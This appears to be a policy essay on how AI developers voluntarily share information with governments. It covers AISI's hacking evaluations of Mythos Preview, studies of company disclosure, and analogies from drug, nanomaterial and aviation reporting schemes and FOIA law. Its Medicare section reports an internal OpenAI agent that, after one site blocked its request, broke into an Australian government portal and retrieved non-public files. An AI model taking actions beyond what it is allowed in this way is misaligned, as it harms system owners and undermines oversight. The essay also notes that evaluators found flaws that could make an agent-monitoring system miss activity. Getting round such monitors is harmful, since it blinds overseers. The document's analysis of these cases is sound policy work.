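In April 2026, AISI published results from its tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

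Those tasks each test a single skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

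AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. AISI had capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expected better results with a higher limit.

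A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, there would be about an 18% chance of a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that test before. Anyone still relying on the April results in May would have underestimated the model.

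AISI also shortened its estimate of how long models' cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. This raised the implied annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

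These findings were new to the public and probably to officials. Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview as dangerous, but sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI could check Anthropic's claims itself and compare the model with other developers' models on the same simulations.

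The effect on decisions is harder to establish. The results changed AISI's own work, as it planned tougher simulations with active defenders. AISI also urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but this standard advice would have made sense without Mythos Preview. It did not report any decision by ministers that followed from the tests.

AISI also doesn't always need a developer's help to learn such things. It regularly runs its tests on publicly available models, so for most models early access lets it learn the same things a few weeks sooner. It had more to gain from access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not publicly released that model. Without Anthropic's cooperation, British officials would have had to rely mainly on what the company and its chosen partners told them.

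There is better evidence that government tests have changed companies' decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses in their safeguards that American and British government testers had found and the companies had then fixed. The findings were new, and the companies could reproduce them. But a company is unlikely to publicise a weakness it did not fix, so these accounts cannot show how often companies ignore what testers tell them.

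### What conversation added to the tests

So far, these are mostly findings from tests. It is much harder to say what governments learned by talking to developers.

The AI Security Institute wants developers' internal results to calibrate its own tests. In the invented case of the 50 hacking tasks, government testers who had recorded 12 successes would suspect a problem with their own set-up if they learned that the company had recorded 23.

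AISI's working methods would let it measure this effect. It designs its tests, and even drafts and approves its reports with gaps for the results, before it receives a model. It leaves the final prompts and settings open because testers have to adapt them to the model, and advice from the company's evaluators should help most with that work. AISI could run the planned tests once before the company's briefing and again afterwards. The difference in scores would be a rough estimate of the briefing's effect, although testers would also improve with practice.

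AISI's account of the Mythos tests contains no such comparison and no mention of advice from Anthropic's staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such advice raised the 73% score, or by how much.

Some of AISI's lessons clearly came from testing. For example, it found that a model can be much better at some kinds of hacking than others, so a low score in one kind does not rule out a high score in another. A developer could have told officials this, but they would have had no reason to believe it until they had tested several kinds themselves.

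The testers also withhold information. AISI asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full methods. When it published its lessons, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security. This caution is sensible, but it means a company's engineers cannot find faults in tests that AISI has not described to them.

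### How many companies share anything

A small number of companies exchange information with AISI. Two studies tried to measure how many developers in a wider group share any information with governments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average company satisfied 53.3% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

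Four of the indicators concern information-sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that the American testing body ran. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing with a government, because they found no evidence that companies passed on non-public information through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with a government, because they signed agreements that let the American testers use their models directly.

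The score of two out of 16 reflects what companies have published about their sharing, so a company that regularly briefed officials in confidence and never mentioned it publicly would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some companies may not be free to disclose what they have told a government. For an earlier article, *MIT Technology Review* avoided part of the problem by asking the first seven signatories directly. Six replied, and the article found less evidence of progress on information-sharing than on red teaming, according to Wang and colleagues.

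The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looked at what companies promise in their published safety frameworks. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. One criterion was whether the company specified what it would share with its peers and with governments.

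Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% on this. Anthropic promised to notify the American government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection, and G42 promised to give the Emirati government more detail than it would publish. Amazon scored 75%. Google DeepMind scored 50%, because it listed the information it would share but did not say which "appropriate government authorities" would get it. OpenAI scored 10%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

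One study therefore lists OpenAI as one of two companies with a proven record of sharing, while the other ranks it near the bottom. Both results can be right, because OpenAI had signed a testing agreement but had not specified in its framework what it would tell anyone. xAI is a similar case. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI promised in its February 2025 framework to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but said in the August version only that it "may" do so. Nine months later, xAI agreed to let the American government test its models. Written promises seem to be a poor guide to what companies do, at least when governments are also negotiating with them directly.

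Neither study can measure how candid companies are, because a company could give testers access to every model and publish an exemplary framework without volunteering that a test had gone wrong.

### Testing on the developer's terms

Government testers usually have little time. Even AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, so AISI can do little else if a developer provides a model two weeks before release. AISI has considered doing most of its testing earlier, on a similar version of the model. But within a month, the newer Mythos Preview did something that the earlier version had failed to do, so results from a similar version can be misleading.

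The testers also start with less background information than the company's staff and cannot easily check what they receive. AISI can measure a model's performance itself, but it cannot test a company's statement that its evaluators spent three weeks on elicitation, or that nobody noticed anything odd during training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside reviews of AI companies. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where reviewers depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They think reviewers could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

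Developers have a good deal of influence over how outsiders assess them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can affect when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and gave all of them a score of zero.

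Because sharing is voluntary, it is awkward for a testing body to displease a company. Suppose testers find a serious weakness shortly before a launch and want to publish it. Without making any threat, the company can deliver its next model a week late, send a junior engineer to the briefing or withhold its internal results. The testers know this, so they may soften their wording without being asked.

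There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, though such evidence would be hard to find. The Mythos results are a poor test of its independence because they broadly supported what Anthropic had said about its own model, so the company had little reason to object. AISI thinks the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe, and this position helps protect against companies advertising a government test as an endorsement.

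### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When one government body's website blocked its request for data, the agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach itself and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

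| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
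| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI had discovered the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, so the company waited about a month before telling anyone in Australia. No law required it to tell them. California's 15-day limit for reporting critical incidents probably would not have covered the breach, since nobody was hurt.

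By the three tests, the exchange was useful. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. Its security testers confirmed the weakness, and its staff checked their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. They then shut the portal. But the information would have been far more useful in August, or in June if OpenAI had been watching its agents more closely. For 88 days after the agent used the weakness, anyone else who found it could have done the same.

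The email was fairly candid. OpenAI's security team described what the model had read, disclosed that it had created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The team sent the email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia first rated the incident low impact, and five days passed before Australia's signals intelligence agency heard about it. On 19 September, an official told a minister's adviser that he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute because the agency had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. The adviser suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

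A developer with a regular contact at the institute could have phoned that person in August, but personal contact doesn't guarantee disclosure. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally told of the breach. If that is right, OpenAI had a chance to raise it in person, although Altman may not have known about it.

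Information Age's timeline also shows that the signals agency contacted OpenAI's Australian staff for more context, and that Services Australia had several discussions with the company on 19 September. It does not show what those discussions added to the email. Officials as well as companies can find it convenient to keep an exchange private, and according to the timeline, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

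Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he was deeply disappointed that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", and that he promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted at a parliamentary hearing in October that its initial responses "fell short".

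Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, and it came before any new law. But a prime minister had already publicly rebuked OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better monitoring and how much from fear of another scandal.

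At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian websites, Infobae reports. This was new and reassuring, but the politicians had no obvious way to check it. Both companies told parliament they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time.

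### Evaluators inside the company

A company can tell officials only about problems it has discovered. OpenAI's staff did not know about the breach between June and August, so they could have answered every question from an Australian official honestly without mentioning it.

One way to find such problems is embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work. Inspectors already work on site in banks and nuclear plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at embedded assessment in AI companies.

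In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity and be much less likely to examine it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could not have mentioned it in a briefing, and a government tester using the model remotely would have had no reason to look for it.

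In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They asked staff how the company had put together the data they were analysing, and requested fuller records because the first set had limitations. Their questions helped them judge what was missing from the data, which is a clearer example than anything in AISI's published work of how conversation and evidence can work together. The visit was still seriously limited, because the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

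Charnock and colleagues note that employees may also tell on-site evaluators things in informal conversation that they would not say through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. They list this as a risk, because evaluators could pick up trade secrets in the same way, but it is also one of the main attractions for anyone who wants candour. An embedded evaluator can also compare what staff say with what the systems do, whereas an official on the phone has to trust the caller or ask for the logs.

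Companies have reasons to hesitate before agreeing to an outside assessment. An evaluator's records can end up in court. An American judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one takes on legal and reputational risks that a less open rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and a chance for the company to correct errors before publication. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that outsiders most need.

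The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. These evaluators would come from outside government, so officials would learn of their findings only if someone published a report or told them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, serious concerns would go first to the company's board or a similar body, and to a government only if that failed to resolve them.

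## What voluntary schemes in medicines, nanomaterials and aviation achieved

Governments' exchanges with AI developers are only a few years old, and most of what they produce is confidential. Some older voluntary schemes in other industries have left better records. From the mid-2000s, drug companies could show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) early genetic research that the law did not require them to submit. Makers of nanomaterials could tell the British and American governments about their products. American pilots have been reporting safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA since 1976. The British nanomaterials scheme received eleven submissions in a little over two years, while NASA's scheme has collected more than two million reports.

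### Drug companies and early genetic data

Pharmacogenomics is the study of how people's genes affect their response to a drug. *DNA, Drugs and Chariots* (2010), a commentary on the FDA's first decade in the field, reports that by the early 2000s drug companies had been doing exploratory pharmacogenomic work for over ten years but were reluctant to share it. They feared that FDA reviewers would base decisions on immature results or demand extra studies. According to Pink Sheet's *A Milestone Moment For Pharmacogenomics*, they also worried that if a genetic test identified patients a drug would not help, the FDA might restrict the drug to the remaining patients and so shrink its market.

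The idea of a "safe harbor" for such data emerged at a workshop in 2002, and the FDA set out the final terms in *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005). Whether a company had to submit a result depended largely on how well established it was. The FDA treated a genetic test result as a "valid biomarker" if it came from a test system with well-established performance and a body of evidence explained its medical or biological significance. Companies had to report results that scientists widely accepted as valid. They also had to report less established results if they used them to choose doses or patients for a trial, or to argue that a drug was safe or effective. Most other data were optional, including broad scans of gene activity that might produce no useful results.

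The FDA promised not to use data that companies submitted voluntarily in regulatory decisions. This protection applied only while the meaning of a result was uncertain. If new information later made the ordinary rules apply to a result, the company had to submit it under those rules.

FDA (2005) explained that a separate group of experts reviewed the voluntary data so that the data would not influence the review of ordinary applications. But the separation was incomplete, because the same group also advised the ordinary reviewers on genetic data when asked. In return for its data, a company got an informal meeting, experts' comments on its work and an idea of how the agency's thinking was developing. The FDA would accept a journal manuscript with the data attached, which kept the exchange informal, but it wanted enough detail to repeat the company's analysis instead of relying on the company's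 word.

Companies could also meet American and European regulators together, under a procedure set out in the FDA and European Medicines Agency's *General principles Processing Joint FDA EMEA Voluntary Genomic Data Submissions*. These meetings took place by video across time zones and needed so much planning that they were hardly informal any more.

The FDA hoped for 20 voluntary genomic data submissions a year, but it took several years even to come close, according to Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission*. By December 2009 it had received just over 40 in total. By March 2023 it had received only a little over 50, according to FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions; Draft Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2023). Three years into the scheme, an FDA official said companies were becoming more comfortable with the agency's ability to keep the voluntary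 data separate. But many large companies never submitted anything. *DNA, Drugs and Chariots* suggests that they may still have distrusted the FDA, been confused about which data were optional, or decided that submitting was not worth the effort.

The FDA's reviewers started with little experience, and the agency credits the scheme with teaching it how companies were using genomics to develop drugs and giving it practice in handling and analysing the data. *New Paradigms in Drug Discovery* (Pacanowski, 2012), a set of slides by the then leader of the FDA's genomics team, lists 14 of the 34 new drugs approved in 2011 as raising genetic questions, such as whether people with a particular gene variant needed a different dose. The slides do not show that voluntary data helped with any of the 14. The FDA also added genetic information to the labels of several older drugs in those years, but *DNA,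 Drugs and Chariots* attributes these changes mostly to clinical trials and other patient studies. The scheme plausibly educated the FDA, but that claim comes from the FDA itself, and nobody can say how much its staff would have learned anyway.

In 2023 the FDA announced plans to close the scheme, because companies were using it less and had other ways to discuss this kind of research. At the same time, it proposed new guidance on what companies must submit. According to RAPS, an industry working group and Pfizer objected that the guidance would greatly increase the number of compulsory submissions, since most exploratory data had been optional until then. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. There is no evidence that the voluntary submissions led to the proposal, and rules would probably have become stricter anyway as the field matured. Still, when companies help officials understand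 a new technology, the officials may later use that knowledge to write rules.

### Two schemes for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, where they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In the mid-2000s, the British and American governments did not know exactly which nanomaterials were on sale or how harmful they might be, so both asked companies to tell them.

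Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) launched its scheme first, in September 2006. It asked manufacturers, importers, users and researchers to send whatever data they had on the properties and possible risks of their nanomaterials. In a consultation on the plan, companies asked who would own the data and what the government would do with them. Several respondents suggested that a third party, such as a trade association, could collect the data. Defra (2006) promised to accept submissions through trade associations and to keep them confidential unless the owner agreed otherwise. If someone requested the data under freedom of information law, Defra said it would consult the owner, but it did not promise to refuse the request.

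Confidentiality also did not address how the government would use the information. The scheme was meant to help it decide what controls were needed, and Defra said it would act as fast as possible if the evidence justified them. Some respondents had wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start. Defra, which was hoping companies would volunteer the evidence needed to justify compulsion, answered that it did not have enough.

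The minister responsible called it critical that as many organisations as possible take part, and the head of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). Few companies took part. *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) counted six submissions after seven months, two of them from academics, though Defra believed more were on the way. By that autumn the total was nine, and an official advisory committee had concluded that clearer guidance was needed to attract more (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The total was still nine the following May, when Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

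In the United States, the EPA launched its own scheme in January 2008 and tried much harder to recruit. It approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the scheme at over 30 meetings. In the basic part, companies reported what they already knew about their materials, and in the other part they worked with the agency on a plan for new tests. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to take part in the testing, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009).

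The agency compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials and products, and estimated that about 90% of the different nanomaterials probably on sale had gone unreported. The estimate is rough because the databases included foreign suppliers and products outside the agency's remit, and nobody had checked that every product advertised as "nano" contained nanomaterials. The scheme did better on the most important materials, covering 12 of the 14 that an international testing programme had chosen as representative.

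The EPA called the scheme a success so far because it had quickly learned a good deal about what companies made, how the materials were used and how companies protected their workers. But very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happened to the materials in the environment, and the agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund criticised the lack of safety data in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). It and the EPA disagreed more about the scheme's purpose than about the facts. Officials gained a partial picture of the market but learned little about the risks.

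Volunteering also drew the regulator's attention to some companies. The agency found 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals, which companies generally have to report to it before making them commercially. Technology Law Source (2009) said the companies should be relieved by a disclaimer that the report did not represent official policy. But the report also listed as a benefit that the scheme had helped the EPA find and follow up with several companies that needed to file notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. Those companies had legal duties whether they volunteered or not, and the agency could hardly ignore what it had learned. Still, the EPA was less likely to contact a competitor that had stayed silent.

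The agency eventually made reporting compulsory. Under a rule that took effect in August 2017, more than nine years after the voluntary scheme began, companies had to report once on the composition, volume, uses and known health effects of the nanomaterials they made or processed. Companies planning to make a new nanomaterial generally had to report 135 days beforehand. Small companies were exempt. The rule probably reached many of the firms that had not joined the voluntary scheme, but it did not require new tests, so it could not fill the gap in the toxicity data.

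### Pilots and NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the pilots for an approach, and they took this to mean that they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those of other airlines.

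The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme that offered pilots limited immunity from penalties. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend the licence of anyone who admitted a mistake. So the FAA asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976.

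A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if the scheme were fully anonymous. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing. If a report points to a present danger, such as a misleading chart or confusing runway markings, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes many reports in a searchable database.

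FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for instance from radar records, it can still put the violation on record, but it will generally waive the penalty for anyone who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

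NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports is limited evidence of the scheme's success, because pilots who fear that a controller noticed their mistake will file to protect themselves. Since the reports are voluntary and come mostly from airline crews, NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is. Nobody checks most of them against other evidence, and NASA fully analyses only some. They are useful for identifying particular hazards, such as a chart that has confused several unconnected crews. Nobody can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

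### What went with useful information

| | FDA genetic data | Defra nanomaterials | EPA nanomaterials | NASA aviation reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the information | A separate expert group within the regulator | The department considering new controls | The regulator's chemicals office | A research agency with no power over pilots |
| What use was barred | Regulatory decisions, until ordinary submission rules applied | Publication without consent, within the limits of freedom of information law | Publication of confidential business information | FAA enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |
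| What the contributor got back | Expert comments and an informal meeting | Little, apart from a chance to inform future rules | A place on a public list of participants and a chance to inform future rules | Waiver of the penalty for most unintentional violations |
| Who stayed away | Many large drug companies | Apparently most of the industry | Makers of many of the materials on sale; about 90% of those materials went unreported | Unknown, but mechanics report far less than airline pilots |

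The pattern suggests that people share more when the receiver cannot use what they say against them and when they get something definite in return. Submission counts are a poor test of this, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and their short form takes far less work than a package of laboratory data. Among the company schemes, the one with the strongest protection did not attract the most contributors. The EPA heard from 29 companies and associations in less than a year without promising to keep their data out of regulation. The FDA barred regulatory use of the data it received, but this was not enough to win over the drug industry, and it took about six years to collect just over 40 submissions.

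The promise of protection may have had more effect on the kind of information that companies shared. The FDA received uncertain findings in enough detail to repeat the analysis, whereas the EPA learned what companies made but little about whether it was dangerous. Another explanation is that the law requires drug companies to test their products extensively before selling them, so they had plenty of data to share. Many nanomaterial makers had never tested theirs for toxicity, so they had no such studies to share, whatever protection they were promised. AI developers are more like drug companies in this respect, since they run many tests of their own.

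Of the three cases, aviation comes closest to an experiment. The FAA offered immunity in 1975, but many pilots still distrusted the scheme. When NASA took over the following year, the pilots, the regulator and the basic terms stayed largely the same, but the reports now went to an agency that could not punish the pilots. This is good evidence that who receives the reports matters, as well as the promise of immunity. It is still a single comparison, and the first version had less than a year to earn pilots' trust. Aviation also attracts attention because its scheme worked, and similar schemes that failed may have left no record. The three cases show that a protected voluntary channel can produce useful information, but not how much each feature contributed or whether the same features would work elsewhere.

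### Why AI developers are a harder case

NASA can protect a pilot by removing the pilot's name from a report because thousands of others could have written the same one. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so even an anonymous report that an unreleased model had solved 23 of 50 hacking tasks would point to one or two of them. A neutral body could still keep the details from regulators, but it could pass on little specific information without identifying the company. It could more safely share a general finding, such as a fault in a test that every developer uses.

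The small number of companies does help AI officials, because they know every company they should be hearing from, whereas the EPA had to search databases to estimate what it was missing. But the EPA would have been very pleased with reports on nine nanomaterials out of ten, while AI officials need nearly every frontier developer to take part, because the one in ten that stays silent may have the most dangerous model.

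Pilots also benefit personally from reporting. An AI evaluator who calls an official mostly puts her employer at risk, and the employer decides whether she may call. A waiver for the company might persuade its managers to allow the call, but it would not protect her if they objected, so she would need separate protection.

The FDA's bargain would work less well for AI because models are released so quickly. A new drug can spend eight to twelve years in clinical development, so officials lose little by waiting for stronger evidence before acting on an early genetic finding. If the evaluator in the invented case shared her suspicion about the nine failed tasks on the same terms, officials could not act on it until the company had rerun the tasks and confirmed that the model solved 32. The rerun might take only a few days, but the company would have a reason to delay it until after the release,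 because a confirmed result would lose its protection. Meanwhile, officials would know that the model was probably over the company's own danger threshold but could do nothing to stop its release.

A shorter period of protection would limit the delay, but it would also give the company less reason to talk. Officials would have to offer something else, and the rewards in the older schemes look small compared with what an AI developer has at stake. A pilot who reports avoids a licence suspension of a few weeks or months. A drug company that came to the FDA risked part of the market for one of its products and got expert advice in return. Free advice from a government laboratory would not have made up for what happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when its two most capable models were effectively off the market for part of the season after a rival reported a jailbreak.

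## What governments may do with what they are told

When the hypothetical evaluator told an official about her model's nine suspicious failures, he wrote "23/50, maybe low 30s" in his notes. If he works for the American testing body, that note is a federal record. Other agencies, enforcement lawyers, journalists, people suing the company, members of Congress and allied governments may want to see it. Her employer will want to know what each of them can obtain before it lets her call again.

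### Inside the government

American law sets few general limits on what one federal agency may tell another. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. But agencies generally consider employees authorised to share the information with colleagues who need it for official work. The company therefore depends for protection mainly on its testing agreement and the unpublished White House framework.

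Besides promising to keep a developer's information confidential, a government can accept a use restriction, which limits what it may do with the information. The FAA, for example, may not use pilots' reports to NASA for enforcement. A use restriction often matters more to a developer than confidentiality, because the agency receiving the information may be the one that can penalise the developer.

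A narrow use restriction would stop an enforcement lawyer from quoting the evaluator's remark against her employer, but he could still read it, demand the logs and rely on those. A broad restriction would also stop him from following up on the remark. Under a broad restriction, a company that expected an investigation could mention the problem in a phone call and later claim that all the evidence against it came from that call.

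In American criminal law, prosecutors can still charge a witness whom the government compelled to testify under immunity, but they must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. An AI regulator could accept the same burden, although it would have to record what it knew before each conversation with a developer.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with each other under a different kind of agreement, which lists what recipients may do with the information, such as improving their safeguards, safety tests or incident plans. Each use must serve safety or security. A government could accept such a list only with an exception for emergencies, because an official who learned that a model was helping someone attack a power grid would have to act.

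### When a journalist asks for the file

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. For 27 years, agencies could more easily use Exemption 4 to withhold information a company had volunteered than information the government had demanded.

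That difference came from a dispute about nuclear safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up an institute that collected candid accounts of safety problems from plant employees. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission would not pass them on without the institute's consent. In 1984, a campaign group called Critical Mass Energy Project asked the commission for the reports.

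In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held by seven votes to four that volunteered commercial information is confidential if the company would not customarily publish it. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that companies would stop cooperating if agencies released what they had shared in confidence. In 1991, a panel of the court had wanted testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk, but the full court decided the case without it. The court kept an older, stricter test for information that companies had to provide, under which the agency usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

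The campaigners objected that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by having companies volunteer what the agency could compel. They alleged that the commission had planned to require much wider reporting until the institute took over the job. The D.C. Circuit replied that FOIA does not oblige agencies to use their powers in the way that discloses the most information. In her dissent, then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that companies could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to show a custom of doing so.

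The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended the distinction between volunteered and compelled information. A South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received from the food-stamp programme. The lower courts ordered release because it would not substantially harm the shops' competitive position. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three and rejected the harm test altogether. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, feared that agencies would withhold information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

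The Supreme Court's ruling on Exemption 4 gave compelled information roughly the protection that volunteered information already had, and volunteered information lost little. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* therefore gives agencies one approach for both. A developer that wants to keep a test result from journalists no longer has much reason to prefer sharing it voluntarily to submitting it in a compulsory report. The campaigners' objection is also somewhat weaker, but only because the public can now see less of what companies must report.

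The distinction now matters only for whether the government promised confidentiality. The Supreme Court left open whether something stays confidential if the government gave no such assurance when it received the information. The Department of Justice advises agencies to consider whether they gave one, and says that an assurance can be implied, for instance by an agency's long history of protecting similar information. A reporting scheme will usually have written rules on confidentiality, but an official and a developer talking by phone may never mention it. The official could remove most of the doubt by promising confidentiality at the start of the call.

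### Gaps in the exemption

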